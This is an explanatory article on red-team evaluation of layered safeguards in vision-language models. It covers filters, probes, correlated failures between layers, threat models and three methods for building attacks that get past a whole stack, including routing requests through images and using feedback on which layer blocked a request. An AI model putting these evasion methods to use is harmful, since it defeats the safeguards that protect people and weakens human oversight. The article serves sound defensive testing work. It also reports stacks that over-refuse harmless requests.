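# Red-team evaluation of layered defences in multimodal models

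## What a layered defence is and how a request passes through it

A layered defence is a set of separate safeguards in and around an AI model, so that a harmful request that gets past one still has to get past the rest. Developers use layered defences to keep vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text together and answer in text, from helping with things like biological weapons or break-ins to computer systems. Each safeguard is a layer, and the layers, in the order they act, form the stack. A stack usually includes training that teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests. Much of the rest is classifiers, smaller programs that sort text or images into harmful and harmless.

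A VLM has three main parts. The vision encoder cuts a picture into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. A small connecting network, the projector, converts those lists into the form the language model uses for words. The language model then reads the converted patches and the typed question as one sequence and writes the answer. The parts differ greatly in size. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) joined a vision encoder of 400 million parameters to a language model of 743 billion through a projector of 50 million. This design matters for safety because the patches enter the language model just as words do, so a picture can carry a request into the model without any of it being typed into the text box.

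### Where the idea comes from

Engineers call the principle "defence in depth", a phrase from trench warfare. In the First World War the French and German armies stopped relying on one front line and dug a deep system of connected ones. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Defense in Depth*, by its historian Thomas Wellock, traces how the phrase entered engineering. During the Second World War, those responsible for the plutonium reactors at Hanford, Washington, set up "lines of defense" that included sealed fuel rods, shielding walls, backup cooling and a backup to the backup shutdown system. The phrase "defence in depth" seems to have first appeared in engineering in 1958, for plutonium extraction at Hanford. In 1965 Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, applied it to civilian reactors in a letter to Congress. The principle is also called the Swiss cheese model, because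 each layer of defence has holes, like a slice of cheese, and an accident happens only when the holes line up. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a paper on safeguards for open models, credits that model to Reason's 1990 work.

AI developers adopted the idea because none of their safeguards is reliable alone. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, starts from the premise that attackers usually find a way around any defence that once worked. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help it should refuse, and a universal jailbreak works across many harmful requests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for that company's most capable model at the time, concedes that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this kind. OpenAI's stated aim is to make finding one take a lot of time and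 resources. The company also argues that someone planning a biological attack would need repeated, tailored help over many steps, so it is less worried about a single answer that gets past one layer. That argument is reasonable for long projects but much weaker when a single answer is enough to cause the harm.

The nuclear comparison is also limited because an attacker, unlike a failing pump, searches for the next weak point. How likely several layers are to fail on the same request is a separate problem.

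### The layers in order

Account checks come first, before the user sends a request. The developer may know who holds the account, what the account has done and whether the holder has passed a verification programme. OpenAI makes the model refuse more for accounts that it rates as higher risk, and allows vetted biologists and security researchers somewhat more than the public. Account checks don't examine the request itself, and someone who steals an account benefits from its owner's good record.

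The text input filter checks the user's words before the model answers. It may also check material from other sources. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that the checks on Claude Fable models also cover files, web search results and stored memory, so users can run into a block because of material they never typed. A text filter cannot process images. It also runs before any answer exists, which makes it harder to judge a request that is ambiguous or whose harmful part is scattered through harmless material.

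An image input filter needs to recognise what a picture shows and read any words in it. A classifier that works on pixels alone does only the first. *KidsNanny* (2026), a paper on moderating content for children, excludes such classifiers from its tests on images containing text because they cannot read it. The usual remedy is optical character recognition (OCR), software that converts the words in an image into ordinary text. OpenAI used OCR for GPT-4V, its 2023 VLM, and ran the extracted words through the same kind of moderation as typed ones.

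Even the first job can go badly wrong. *SingGuard* (2026) compares guard models, which are classifiers made from language models, on images without accompanying text. It scores them by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of unsafe images caught with the share of flagged images that were actually unsafe. Meta's Llama Guard 3 Vision scored 0.0025 on pictures of weapons. An evaluator therefore learns very little from being told only that a stack has an image filter.

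The system prompt comes next. It is a block of instructions that the developer places ahead of the conversation. It may tell the model to avoid certain subjects, but only the model's tendency to follow instructions enforces it. Even so, it can stop the model from answering harmless requests. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a model with an added prompt that primed it to refuse left 39 of 100 harmless requests unanswered, compared with 8 when it had no added defence.

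Refusal training works inside the model, so refusals can depend on everything in the model's input: the image, the typed text, the system prompt and the earlier turns. Information from outside the input, such as the same user's conversations last week, is not available. For biology, OpenAI trains Astra's refusals separately from its classifiers so that the two are less likely to share blind spots.

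While the model writes, a probe can read its internal activations, the numbers that the network computes on the way to each word. The simplest version in Cunningham and colleagues' paper takes the activations ψₜ at word-piece t, weights them, adds a constant and squeezes the result into a probability:

p(harmful, given the text up to t) = σ(w·ψₜ + b)

Here w and b are learned from labelled conversations, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Individual scores fluctuate, so during training the researchers average them over a window of consecutive tokens to keep one odd activation from getting a whole answer flagged. A probe adds almost no computation because the model has to compute its activations anyway. *Safe responses matter* (2026) places small classifiers at several depths of a multimodal model and releases an answer only if more than half of them classify it as safe. OpenAI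 uses probes to trigger a further check. When the activations look dangerous, the system pauses the answer partway through, and a separate check examines the content before the text either resumes or stops. A probe works only on the model it was trained on, since activation patterns differ between models.

The output filter reads the model's answer. In *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026), the model rereads its answer in a fresh context containing only that answer and an instruction to look for harm. This check works the same way whether the request was typed or sent as a picture, which is an advantage in a VLM. But it can miss harm because it doesn't see the request. Cunningham and colleagues found that some answers in coded language look innocent alone and make sense only alongside the request. They switched to an "exchange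 classifier", which reads the answer together with the conversation as the model generates it. Human testers then found fewer than half as many serious vulnerabilities per query as they had against separate input and output classifiers, though the new check used about 50% more compute.

Later monitoring looks at accounts after the answers have gone out, so it can lead to a restriction or a ban but cannot take an answer back. It is the layer best placed to connect individually permissible steps that a user has spread over many sessions.

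### What a picture and a sentence mean together

Pictures give a request a second route, and a harmless picture can also become unsafe when combined with a harmless sentence. OCR doesn't help with such combinations. *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) introduces SSU-Bench, a benchmark of these cases. With a picture of a railing at a cliff edge, for example, it is fine to ask whether one can stand behind the railing but not whether one can stand beyond it. Other pairs keep the same sentence and change a detail of the picture, such as turning a traffic light red or adding a detergent pod to a child's saucer.

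The researchers asked three open VLMs whether each combination was safe. Out of 60 image pairs, the models judged both versions correctly in only 15 to 28. In 61 of the 78 cases where a model judged an unsafe picture safe, it correctly answered a direct question about the dangerous detail, so misperception was not the main cause. The benchmark tests yes-or-no verdicts on everyday hazards, so these counts do not give the rate at which a deployed stack would fail under attack. However, a perfect text filter and a perfect image filter, each working alone, would let all of these combinations through, because the text and the image are each harmless on their own.

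When a harmful request is split between an image and a prompt, only a layer that receives both has a chance of catching it. That layer can be the model, a probe, or a joint check of image and prompt such as the one described in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*. Reading the two together is still difficult for specialised guards too. In *SingGuard*'s comparison, the hardest material was hateful memes, where the offence depends on the words and the picture together, and no guard scored above 0.87 on them.

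### Two requests on their way through

Suppose a user photographs a blood-test report and asks what a raised value means. The account is in good standing and the typed question is innocuous. OCR extracts the printed text, which may include the name of a virus, and this can cause the first false alarm. If the filters pass the text, the model explains the value, the probe stays below its threshold, the output filter finds nothing and the user gets an answer. Any of these layers could have wrongly blocked the request. Anthropic deliberately launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, including a "safety margin" of content that was very probably harmless. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a later update cut biology-related interventions by about 85%, and lists interpreting lab results as one use that should now go more smoothly.

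Suppose a user sends a picture and a sentence that together form a request for help with a biological weapon. The account is new, so it has no history that could raise suspicion. The input filters may block the request. If they don't, the model receives both parts and may decline. If it begins to answer, a probe may trigger a pause or the output filter may withhold the text. If none of this happens, the answer reaches the user, and monitoring can then lead only to action on the account.

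*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026), a study of a text filter named Jev, sorts every request into one of four outcomes: input blocked, model refused, output blocked, or answered. The four counts add up to the total number of requests, so they show how many requests each layer stopped. In that stack, the output check ran only on requests with a middling input score. If the filter had rated a harmful request as clearly harmless, it would not have checked the model's output.

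Some deployed systems have a fifth ending, in which a weaker model answers. When a classifier flags a request to a Fable model in the Claude apps, the system by default reruns it on an Opus model, labels the answer with that model's name, and stays on Opus afterwards. If the request tries to extract the model's hidden reasoning, the system stops it without falling back to Opus. API customers have to turn fallback on themselves. The API returns the stop reason "refusal" both when a classifier blocks a request and when the model refuses it, and a separate field identifies the classifier, according to Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide*.

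In a fallback, a different model answers the request, so for an evaluator the result is different from both a block and an ordinary answer. Anthropic found that Fable 5 performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as the weaker Opus 4.8, because Opus 4.8 was answering. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* recounts that several outside organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 for the same reason. A test log therefore needs to include the name of the model that produced each answer.

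### Testing a model, a filter or a stack

Red teaming means attacking a system in a controlled way to find its weaknesses before someone else does. Its most common measure is the attack success rate, which *Against The Achilles' Heel* (Lin, Mu and colleagues, 2024) defines as the number of adversarial requests the model complies with, divided by the number in the test set. The formula doesn't specify how to judge compliance. Some researchers search the answer for stock refusal phrases, while others ask a second model to judge. The denominator also varies, because testers can count either requests or attempts. If they try ten harmful requests twenty times each and succeed once on each of five requests, the rate is 50% by request and 2.5% by attempt.

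The false refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that get no proper answer. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* counts a false refusal whichever layer caused it, because the user cannot tell the difference. Figures for a single layer can look much better. Cunningham and colleagues report that their final system flagged 0.05% of production traffic, but this figure covers only the classifiers, not the model's own refusals.

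Testers evaluate a model by sending requests straight to it with the surrounding filters switched off. OpenAI does this in the main jailbreak evaluations for Astra and notes that they measure "only one layer" of its defences. Testers evaluate a filter by giving it labelled examples and counting its errors, without needing a model to answer. How much those errors matter depends on the defences behind the filter. In an early version of the defence in *A Layered Input-Output Defense*, a classifier labelled 116 of 300 harmful requests as safe. The other protections applied only to flagged requests, so those 116 went to the model with no added defence. The researchers then changed the design to protect every request.

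An end-to-end test sends requests through the assembled stack and scores only what reaches the user. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested Astra with its safeguards in place. The system refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse and allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones. Such figures come closest to what a user or an attacker would experience, but they do not show which layer failed. To find that out, testers need to know where each request stopped. OpenAI gave its private red-teaming contractors feedback on blocking decisions at different stages of the stack.

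## Why a stack's strength cannot be calculated from its layers

The usual argument for stacking defences is based on multiplying their miss rates. If two layers each miss 10% of attacks, the second should catch nine in ten of those that get past the first, leaving 1%. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten safety techniques that each fail one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion times. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, do the same calculation for a chatbot, using invented detection rates. A model that refuses 60% of direct attacks, an input classifier that stops 70% and an output filter that stops 50% together let through 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 6%.

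The calculation is correct only if the failures are independent, meaning that a miss by one layer gives no information about whether another layer will miss the same attack. Dung and Mai also consider the opposite extreme, in which the ten techniques always fail together. The chance of failure then stays at one in ten, and nine of the techniques add no protection.

### The exact formula for two layers

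Suppose two layers judge the same inputs. Let p₁ and p₂ be their miss rates, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses. It is zero if the misses are independent, positive if the layers tend to miss the same attacks, and negative if they tend to miss different ones. The share of attacks that gets past both is

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂))

The formula is an identity, so it holds for any two layers. The covariance of two yes-or-no events is the amount by which their joint frequency exceeds p₁p₂, and ρ is that covariance divided by the square root in the formula. As *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* points out, the multiplication argument is the special case ρ = 0.

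For two layers that each miss 10%, the product is 0.01 and the square root is 0.09. With ρ = 0.5, the joint miss rate is 0.01 + 0.045, or 5.5%, more than five times the 1% given by multiplying the two miss rates. The second layer therefore misses 55% of the attacks that get past the first, although it misses only 10% of attacks overall.

If two layers each miss 10% of attacks, a stack of both can miss anywhere from 0% to 10%. It misses 10%, no better than a single layer, when both layers miss exactly the same attacks, and 0% when they never miss the same one (here the correlation ρ is about −0.11).

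Correlations are also hard to compare from one pair of layers to another. Two layers with different miss rates cannot reach ρ = 1, because the worse layer has to miss some attacks that the better one catches. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, gives the highest possible value, with p₁ as the smaller miss rate:

ρ_max = √(p₁(1−p₂) / (p₂(1−p₁)))

If two layers miss 5% and 20% of attacks, the correlation between their misses can be at most 0.46. At that maximum, the worse layer catches none of the attacks that the better one misses, even though a correlation of 0.46 sounds moderate.

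### Why layers miss the same attacks

Software engineers ran into this problem decades ago. To protect critical systems from bugs, some developers had separate teams write the same program, hoping that the teams would make different mistakes. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reviews the results. In the best-known experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson collected 27 versions of one program and ran each on a million test cases. Versions failed on the same test cases clearly more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

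The teams didn't need to copy each other for this to happen. Eckhardt and Lee showed in 1985 that it is enough for some inputs to be harder than others. Let θ(x) be the chance that a randomly chosen version fails on input x, and suppose that on any given input two versions fail independently. On an input drawn at random, the chance that both fail is still

P(both fail) = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

where E[θ] is the average failure rate and Var(θ) measures how much difficulty varies between inputs. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. In any other case the pair does worse than multiplication predicts.

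Multiplying two filters' miss rates underestimates how many attacks get past both if the same attacks are hard for each filter. Suppose four-fifths of attacks are easy, and each filter misses 2.5% of them. The other fifth are hard, and each filter misses 40% of them. Each filter then misses 10% of attacks overall, and multiplying the two rates gives 1%. But even if the filters' misses are independent within each group, together they miss 0.8 × 0.025² + 0.2 × 0.4², or 3.25%, which is more than three times as many.

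Real filters often share flaws. Darapaneni and colleagues point out that an input that fools one model may also fool a judge built from the same model family, and that two classifiers may both fail to read Telugu written in Latin letters. In a vision-language stack, two filters that rely on the same text-recognition software would both receive the same misread text.

Yang measured how much this matters for checks on AI agents, which read each action an agent proposes, such as deleting a database, before it runs. One layer was a set of fixed rules that looked for patterns in the action's text, and the others were language models acting as judges. On 560 actions that should have been blocked, the rules missed 13.4% and one judge missed 10.5%. Together they missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected from multiplying their miss rates. But two judges that each missed 10.5% missed 5.2% together, rather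 than the expected 1.1%, which works out to a correlation of about 0.43 between their misses.

Yang also converts joint miss rates into a number of layers. If g is the geometric mean of the layers' own miss rates, then

n = ln P(all miss) / ln g

is the number of independent layers, each missing a share g, that would do as well as the actual stack. The imaginary pair with a joint miss rate of 5.5% is worth 1.26 layers. When Yang counted a referral to a human as a miss, any two of the judges were worth roughly 1.2 to 1.4 layers, and the rules plus one judge 1.9 to 2.1. Pairing judges from different vendors brought no clear advantage.

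The result for rules and judges is encouraging, but it doesn't show that they are independent. They missed very few actions together, and the independence test Yang planned in advance failed. No one adapted the actions to get past the checks, and Yang warns that someone who knows the rules could word an action to avoid matching any of their patterns.

### What a second layer still adds

A correlated layer can still be worth having. Adding a second layer to a first reduces the miss rate by

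p₁ × (1 − P(second misses, given that the first missed))

which is above zero whenever the second layer stops anything that the first lets through. At ρ = 0.5, the imaginary pair cuts a 10% miss rate almost in half. Yang's two judges did about the same, going from 10.5% to 5.2%. Knight and Leveson's data are more favourable still. The researchers worked out how groups of three versions would perform if any two could outvote the third, and on average these groups were about ten times as reliable as single versions. The average hid a lot of variation, though, and some groups were considerably less reliable than some single versions.

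Choosing which layer to add is harder, because a layer's accuracy on its own is a poor guide. In Yang's tests, an extra pack of rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but it made no difference to a stack with three judges, which already stopped everything the pack newly caught. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 85.7% of the actions by itself, yet it caught two or three that a trio of judges had let through. It is also not enough for two layers to make unrelated mistakes. On a set of mostly cloud and infrastructure actions that the standard rules were not written for, the rules missed 53%. A layer like that would still let through about half of what its partner missed.

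In *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*, Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003) compared ten measures of diversity in groups of classifiers that decide together. These included the correlation ρ and the "double fault", the share of cases that both members of a pair get wrong. In one experiment they built 14,700 teams of three classifiers from breast cancer data. None of the measures was much use in predicting how far a team would improve on its best member. Kuncheva and Whitaker concluded that aiming for diverse classifiers is sensible, but that nobody yet knew how to measure diversity in a way that helps build better teams.

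Their teams mostly decided by majority vote, whereas in a safety stack one layer is usually enough to block a request. This makes the double fault more useful for stacks than for voting teams. When either of two filters can block a request, the double fault on harmful requests is the share that both filters miss, which is the pair's miss rate. But testers have to run both filters on the same inputs to find it, so they are measuring the pair, not calculating its miss rate from separate results for each filter. Littlewood and colleagues similarly conclude that the reliability of a two-version software system has to be measured on that system.

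### Three different questions about joint failure

Even this kind of measurement has a gap. The formula assumes that both layers judge the same input, while an attacker who adapts will usually write one prompt to beat a text filter and a different one to beat a probe. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* therefore separates three quantities that are easily confused:

- **Shared vulnerability** is the overlap between the harmful requests that an attacker can get past each layer, writing a new prompt for each layer.
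- **Joint failure** is how often two layers both let the same prompt through.
- **The stack's attack success rate** is what an attacker achieves against all the layers working together. An end-to-end test measures this.

The paper calls them "behavior-level co-vulnerability", "prompt-level co-failure" and "assembled-stack residual". None of them limits the others, as a small example shows.

Suppose a tester attacks a text filter and a probe separately with ten harmful requests, and for every request finds one wording that gets past the filter and another that gets past the probe. Both layers are then vulnerable to all ten requests. But if each layer catches every wording that got past the other, the joint failure rate on those wordings is zero.

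Now suppose the tester has less time. The search against the filter succeeds only on requests one to five, and the search against the probe only on requests six to ten. No request appears in both lists, so the measured shared vulnerability is zero. Yet all ten successful prompts might pass both layers if the tester ran them through both. In that case, each search ran out of time before finding the prompts that the other found.

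Neither result shows how the assembled stack will perform. In the first case, an attacker who works against both layers at once may find a wording that passes both, even though the separate searches found none. Or no such wording may exist, because the conditions for passing the two layers conflict. In the second case, prompts that pass both layers in isolation may fail in deployment, because layers act in sequence and some change the input to later ones. A system prompt, for example, can change the model's answer and therefore what the output filter checks. Such interactions can also help the attacker. When the researchers attacked assembled stacks, estimates based on the separate layers overstated the stacks' strength in every comparison precise enough to show a difference.

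The distinction is easy to miss. According to the paper, an earlier version wrongly described defences as failing "on the same inputs" when the experiment had given each defence different inputs.

### The attacker chooses the route

A filter's average miss rate depends on the mix of attacks in the test set. For example, a text filter that cannot read pictures might miss 5% of typed requests and every request inside a picture. If one request in ten is in a picture, the filter misses 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 100%, or 14.5%, of all requests. An attacker who notices the gap will put every request in a picture, and the filter will miss 100% of them.

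Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, dealt with a similar problem in intrusion detection, where software watches a network for signs of a break-in. They recommend measuring detectors separately for each type of attack, because the attackers control the mix. For two detectors A and B, the calculation becomes

P(both miss) = Σᵢ P(i) · (Q_A,i · Q_B,i + covᵢ)

Here P(i) is the share of attacks of type i, Q_A,i and Q_B,i are the detectors' miss rates on that type, and covᵢ is the covariance that remains within the type. This covariance is close to zero when each type is narrow enough that at least one detector performs about equally well on every attack in it.

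The table below applies this to the text filter paired with either a second text filter that has the same miss rates or an image filter that misses 5% of requests in pictures and all typed requests. One request in ten is in a picture, and the filters' misses are independent within each route.

| Stack | Multiplying the average miss rates | Actual miss rate on the test set | Miss rate on the attacker's best route |
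|---|---|---|---|
| Text filter alone | – | 14.5% | 100% (picture) |
| Two text filters | 2.1% | 10.2% | 100% (picture) |
| Text filter and image filter | 13.1% | 5% | 5% (either) |

Multiplying the layers' average miss rates leads to the wrong choice of stack. Two text filters look excellent by that method because each has a fairly low average miss rate, but neither can detect attacks in images. The image filter looks nearly useless on average because it misses 90.5% of the test set, yet it covers exactly the attacks that the text filter cannot detect. Littlewood and Strigini use the term "tailored diversity" for designing each layer to be strongest against the attacks most likely to get through the others. Two layers designed this way can miss fewer attacks together than they would if their failures were independent.

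The 5% in the last row covers only the two routes in the table. A request split between a harmless picture and a harmless sentence still passes both filters every time, so the figure for the best route returns to 100%. A calculation by route is reliable only if its list of routes is complete, and attackers have a strong incentive to look for one that is missing.

Littlewood and Strigini argue that the value of redundancy against a deliberate attacker depends on the attack. They are replying to some security engineers who consider it useless, since whoever can beat one defence can beat a second copy of it. Extra servers add work for an attacker who must guess a separate strong password for each one, but almost none if all the servers have the same hidden flaw. A new layer should therefore be judged by how much more work it makes for someone who has already beaten the rest.

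This also limits the nuclear comparison. Reliability models assume that the mix of inputs is fixed, even if unknown, but an attacker's choices change both the mix and the correlation between layers. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* concludes that any figure for a stack's strength or diversity applies only to a particular combination of stack, attacker and model, and shouldn't be quoted without naming all three.

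### False refusals add up

For harmless requests the arithmetic runs the other way. A harmful request succeeds only if every layer misses it, but a harmless one fails if any single layer blocks it. With false refusal rates f₁ and f₂, the combined rate is

P(either refuses) = f₁ + f₂ − P(both refuse)

Two layers that each refuse 5% of harmless requests will together refuse between 5% and 10% of them. The combined rate is 5% if the layers always refuse the same requests and 10% if they never refuse the same one. If they refuse independently, it is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. Seven independent layers at 5% each would refuse about 30%.

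Overlap helps users here because, with ρ = 0.5, the two layers would refuse only about 7.4% of harmless requests. Testers need a set of harmless requests to measure this correlation, which is separate from the correlation between misses on harmful requests. Layers that make very different mistakes may give better protection but also annoy ordinary users the most. Littlewood and Strigini note a similar trade-off in intrusion detection, where adding a detector can only increase the share of attacks caught but also brings more false alarms.

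The limits of 5% and 10% hold only if each layer makes the same decision in the stack as it does alone. A layer that rewrites the prompt or adds instructions can make the model or a later layer refuse something it would otherwise have allowed. The stack in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* refused some harmless requests that none of its layers refused separately, so even the sum of the layers' false refusal rates is not a guaranteed maximum for the stack's rate.

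## How a test attack on the whole stack is designed

Testers cannot calculate a stack's strength from its layers, so they have to attack the assembled stack. The easiest way is to replay a published collection of jailbreaks and count the successes, but this usually makes the stack look stronger than it is.

### Why old attacks are not enough

Researchers first learned from image classifiers that a defence should be tested with attacks designed for it. Tiny changes to a picture can make a classifier mislabel it, and for years researchers proposed defences, tested them against existing attacks and reported success. Others then wrote attacks for those particular defences and got past them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) therefore calls for adaptive attacks, which testers build after the defence is complete, using what they know about how it works. The testers are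 limited only by the threat model, a statement of what the attacker knows and can do. If the developers later change the defence, the testers have to adapt the attack again.

Researchers took up this advice, but often applied it badly. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of new defences tested against adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to nearly all by 2020. Yet they substantially weakened all thirteen recent defences they attacked, using well-known techniques. A common mistake was to reuse an attack written for an earlier defence without adjusting it. No single attack would have worked on all thirteen, so Tramèr and colleagues concluded that evaluators must tailor the test to each defence.

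Defences for language models can also stop fixed attacks but fail against adaptive ones, which are tailored to the defence being tested. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that a model reads. Most of the original papers reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Two defences that had let through as little as 1% of a benchmark's fixed attacks let through over 95% of the adaptive ones.

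Nasr and colleagues blame the fixed attack sets. The sets are small, and developers often use known attacks to build their defences, while real attackers keep inventing new ones. The retests mostly covered one defence at a time, so they don't give a success rate for any stack. They do show how wrong a layer's published miss rate can be, even before it is multiplied by another layer's rate. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) describes adaptive evaluation as a prerequisite for credible safety claims.

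### Who the attacker is and what they can see

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends that developers first write down what their safeguards must prevent, which attackers they have in mind and what they assume about those attackers. The choice of attacker determines which layers the test covers. For example, testers who use a verified account skip the checks that might have blocked an outsider.

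The next choice is how much the attacker knows. A white-box attacker can see everything inside a model and calculate how each small change to the input would affect the result. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs, which may include numerical scores or just the final text. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) places a grey-box attacker between these two, who might know a model's architecture but not its learned values. The attacker's knowledge can also differ between layers of a stack. For example, a developer might put a secret model behind a text filter that anyone can download.

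Nasr and colleagues assume that attackers know the design of the defence, a convention that security researchers trace to Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883. They retested MELON, a defence against prompt injection that compares two runs of a model and relies on attackers not knowing how the second run works. The same kind of automated attack succeeded 76% of the time without that knowledge and 95% with it.

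Feedback matters too. McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025), in *STACK*, distinguish three levels of access to the parts of a stack:

- With separable access, the attacker can run each layer alone.
- With semi-separable access, the attacker has to send everything through the whole stack but can tell which layer blocked it.
- With inseparable access, the attacker learns only whether an answer came back.

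Separable access can be realistic, even though someone who could run the bare model would have no need to beat the filters. Some companies offer their filters as separate services, and an attacker may have a similar stack to practise on. Semi-separable access, where the attacker can tell which layer blocked a request, is common. Anthropic's API, for instance, identifies the classifier responsible. Differences in wording or response time can also reveal the layer. McKenzie and colleagues advise developers to make all refusals look alike and to run every layer even after one has blocked the request.

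Evaluators should give the attacker their log of which layer stopped each request only if a real attacker would have the same information under the threat model. If a developer claims that outsiders cannot tell which layer stopped a request, evaluators should test that claim before relying on it.

The last part of the threat model is the search budget, which can limit queries, computing or time. These limits are not interchangeable. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026), which deals with attackers who copy a model by training on its answers, counts only the queries and the number of different prompts. It leaves out computation on the attacker's own machines because the provider cannot control it. The same reasoning applies to safety stacks, where each query also gives the developer's monitoring another chance to detect the attacker.

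Nasr and colleagues give the attacker plenty of computing power because they want to know whether a defence works at all. They think a defence shouldn't count as secure if an attacker with a cluster of graphics processors can break it in 24 hours. OpenAI has the more modest aim of making universal jailbreaks require substantial resources to find. To test that, evaluators need to measure attack success at several budgets. If no attack succeeds, they can conclude only that they found none within the largest budget they tried.

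### What counts as success

An attack on a stack succeeds only if every layer admits the same attempt and the answer provides the harmful help that the attacker originally wanted. Let q₀ be the original request and r the answer to the attacker's altered version of it. For a stack of n layers,

success = a₁ · a₂ · … · aₙ · h(q₀, r)

Here aᵢ is 1 if layer i admits the attempt and 0 if it blocks it. The last term, h, is 1 if the grader finds the answer both harmful and useful as a reply to q₀, and 0 otherwise. The attempt fails if any term is 0.

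The grader has to compare the answer with the original request, because an attacker can always get an answer by asking for something harmless. McKenzie and colleagues counted an answer only if the grader gave it top marks for being both specific and convincing.

Getting past a filter is a different result from getting past the stack, and *SelfGrader* (2026) reports the two rates separately. Suppose testers send 100 altered requests. The input filter admits 60, the model answers 40 of those, the output filter releases 30 answers, and 12 of them contain the help the attacker wanted. The attack gets past the input filter 60% of the time, but its success rate per request is 12%.

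An automated attack also needs a score to guide its search, and a badly chosen score can ruin the test. Tramèr and colleagues found defences whose original testers had maximised a quantity that did not track success, so even a perfect search could have failed. The red-teaming system in *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (2026) usually scores what the protected application returns, which suits a test of the whole stack. For one target, a detector of personal information, the score is how confidently the detector misses that information. This suits a test of the detector, but it doesn't measure whether an attack gets past the layers behind it.

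Search can also find answers that the grader wrongly scores as successes. Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand for this reason, and *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* used a grader that played no part in the search.

Evaluators should fix the stack's settings before the attack begins, because a stack can stop every attack by refusing every request. *SoK* (2025), a review of jailbreak filters, considers security alongside running costs and usefulness. To compare stacks fairly, McKenzie and colleagues adjusted each one to refuse 15% of a set of harmless requests. They concede that this rate is too high for most products, so their tests favoured the defender.

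### Three ways to build a combined attack

Testers can attack the layers one at a time, search for a single input that gets past all of them at once, or develop the attack on a copy of the stack and then use it on the real one.

| Method | What it assumes | Main cost | Why it might fail against a weak stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer after another | The attacker can tell which layer blocked an attempt | Many queries to the real stack | Parts that work separately may clash |
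| All layers at once | The attacker can check each candidate against every layer | Computing, especially for large filters | The search may end before it finds an input that passes everything |
| On a copy | The attacker has a stack that resembles the real one | Building the copy | The copy may differ too much from the original |

Attacking one layer at a time breaks a hard problem into smaller ones, but the order matters because testers can't see how later layers would have handled an input that the input filter blocks. On a text-only stack, an attack that McKenzie and colleagues built this way succeeded on 71% of harmful requests, compared with 0% for the best ready-made attack. The computing took 507 hours on a high-end graphics processor and cost about $1,000, excluding the considerable cost of finding settings that worked.

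Searching for attacks against all the layers together accounts for their effects on each other from the start. But it can take a lot of computation, because a search may try hundreds of candidates for each request. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* checked every candidate against the layers that need little compute, but used a more compute-intensive guard model only at intervals. A developer can run this kind of test more easily than an outsider because it owns all the layers.

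An attack developed on a copy sends few queries to the real stack, so monitoring has less chance of catching it. McKenzie and colleagues spent only about $30 on computing for theirs, and it succeeded less than half as often as the layer-by-layer attack. Even that result somewhat overstates the attack's success because, to save time, they chose which candidates to carry over by trying them on separate layers of the real stack. An attacker who could not access the layers separately could not do this.

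None of the three methods is always the strongest. A developer who wants a demanding test should search for attacks that get past all the layers at once, and add the layer-by-layer method if its product reveals which layer blocked a request. An attack developed on a copy of the stack better shows what an outsider could do with little feedback. If that attack fails, however, the stack may be strong or the copy may be poor. For a VLM, a realistic copy also needs similar image filters and text-recognition software.

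### When the parts of an attack interfere

A change that gets an attack past one layer can make it less effective against another. For example, rewording a request until the input filter accepts it may make the request so vague that the answer is useless. McKenzie and colleagues found that, with the filters switched off, their combined attack got harmful answers less often than the ready-made attack they had started from. The parts aimed at the filters had made the model's answers less helpful or less relevant.

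A similar conflict arose in earlier research on image classifiers. Some developers added a detector for altered pictures, so an attacker had to fool the classifier and the detector at the same time. Progress on one goal could undo progress on the other. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021) reduced this conflict by changing how the attack searched for a picture that would fool both. The accuracy of the protected classifiers fell to 0%, and the detectors did worse than random guessing. The combined defences had seemed strong partly because the earlier attacks were weak.

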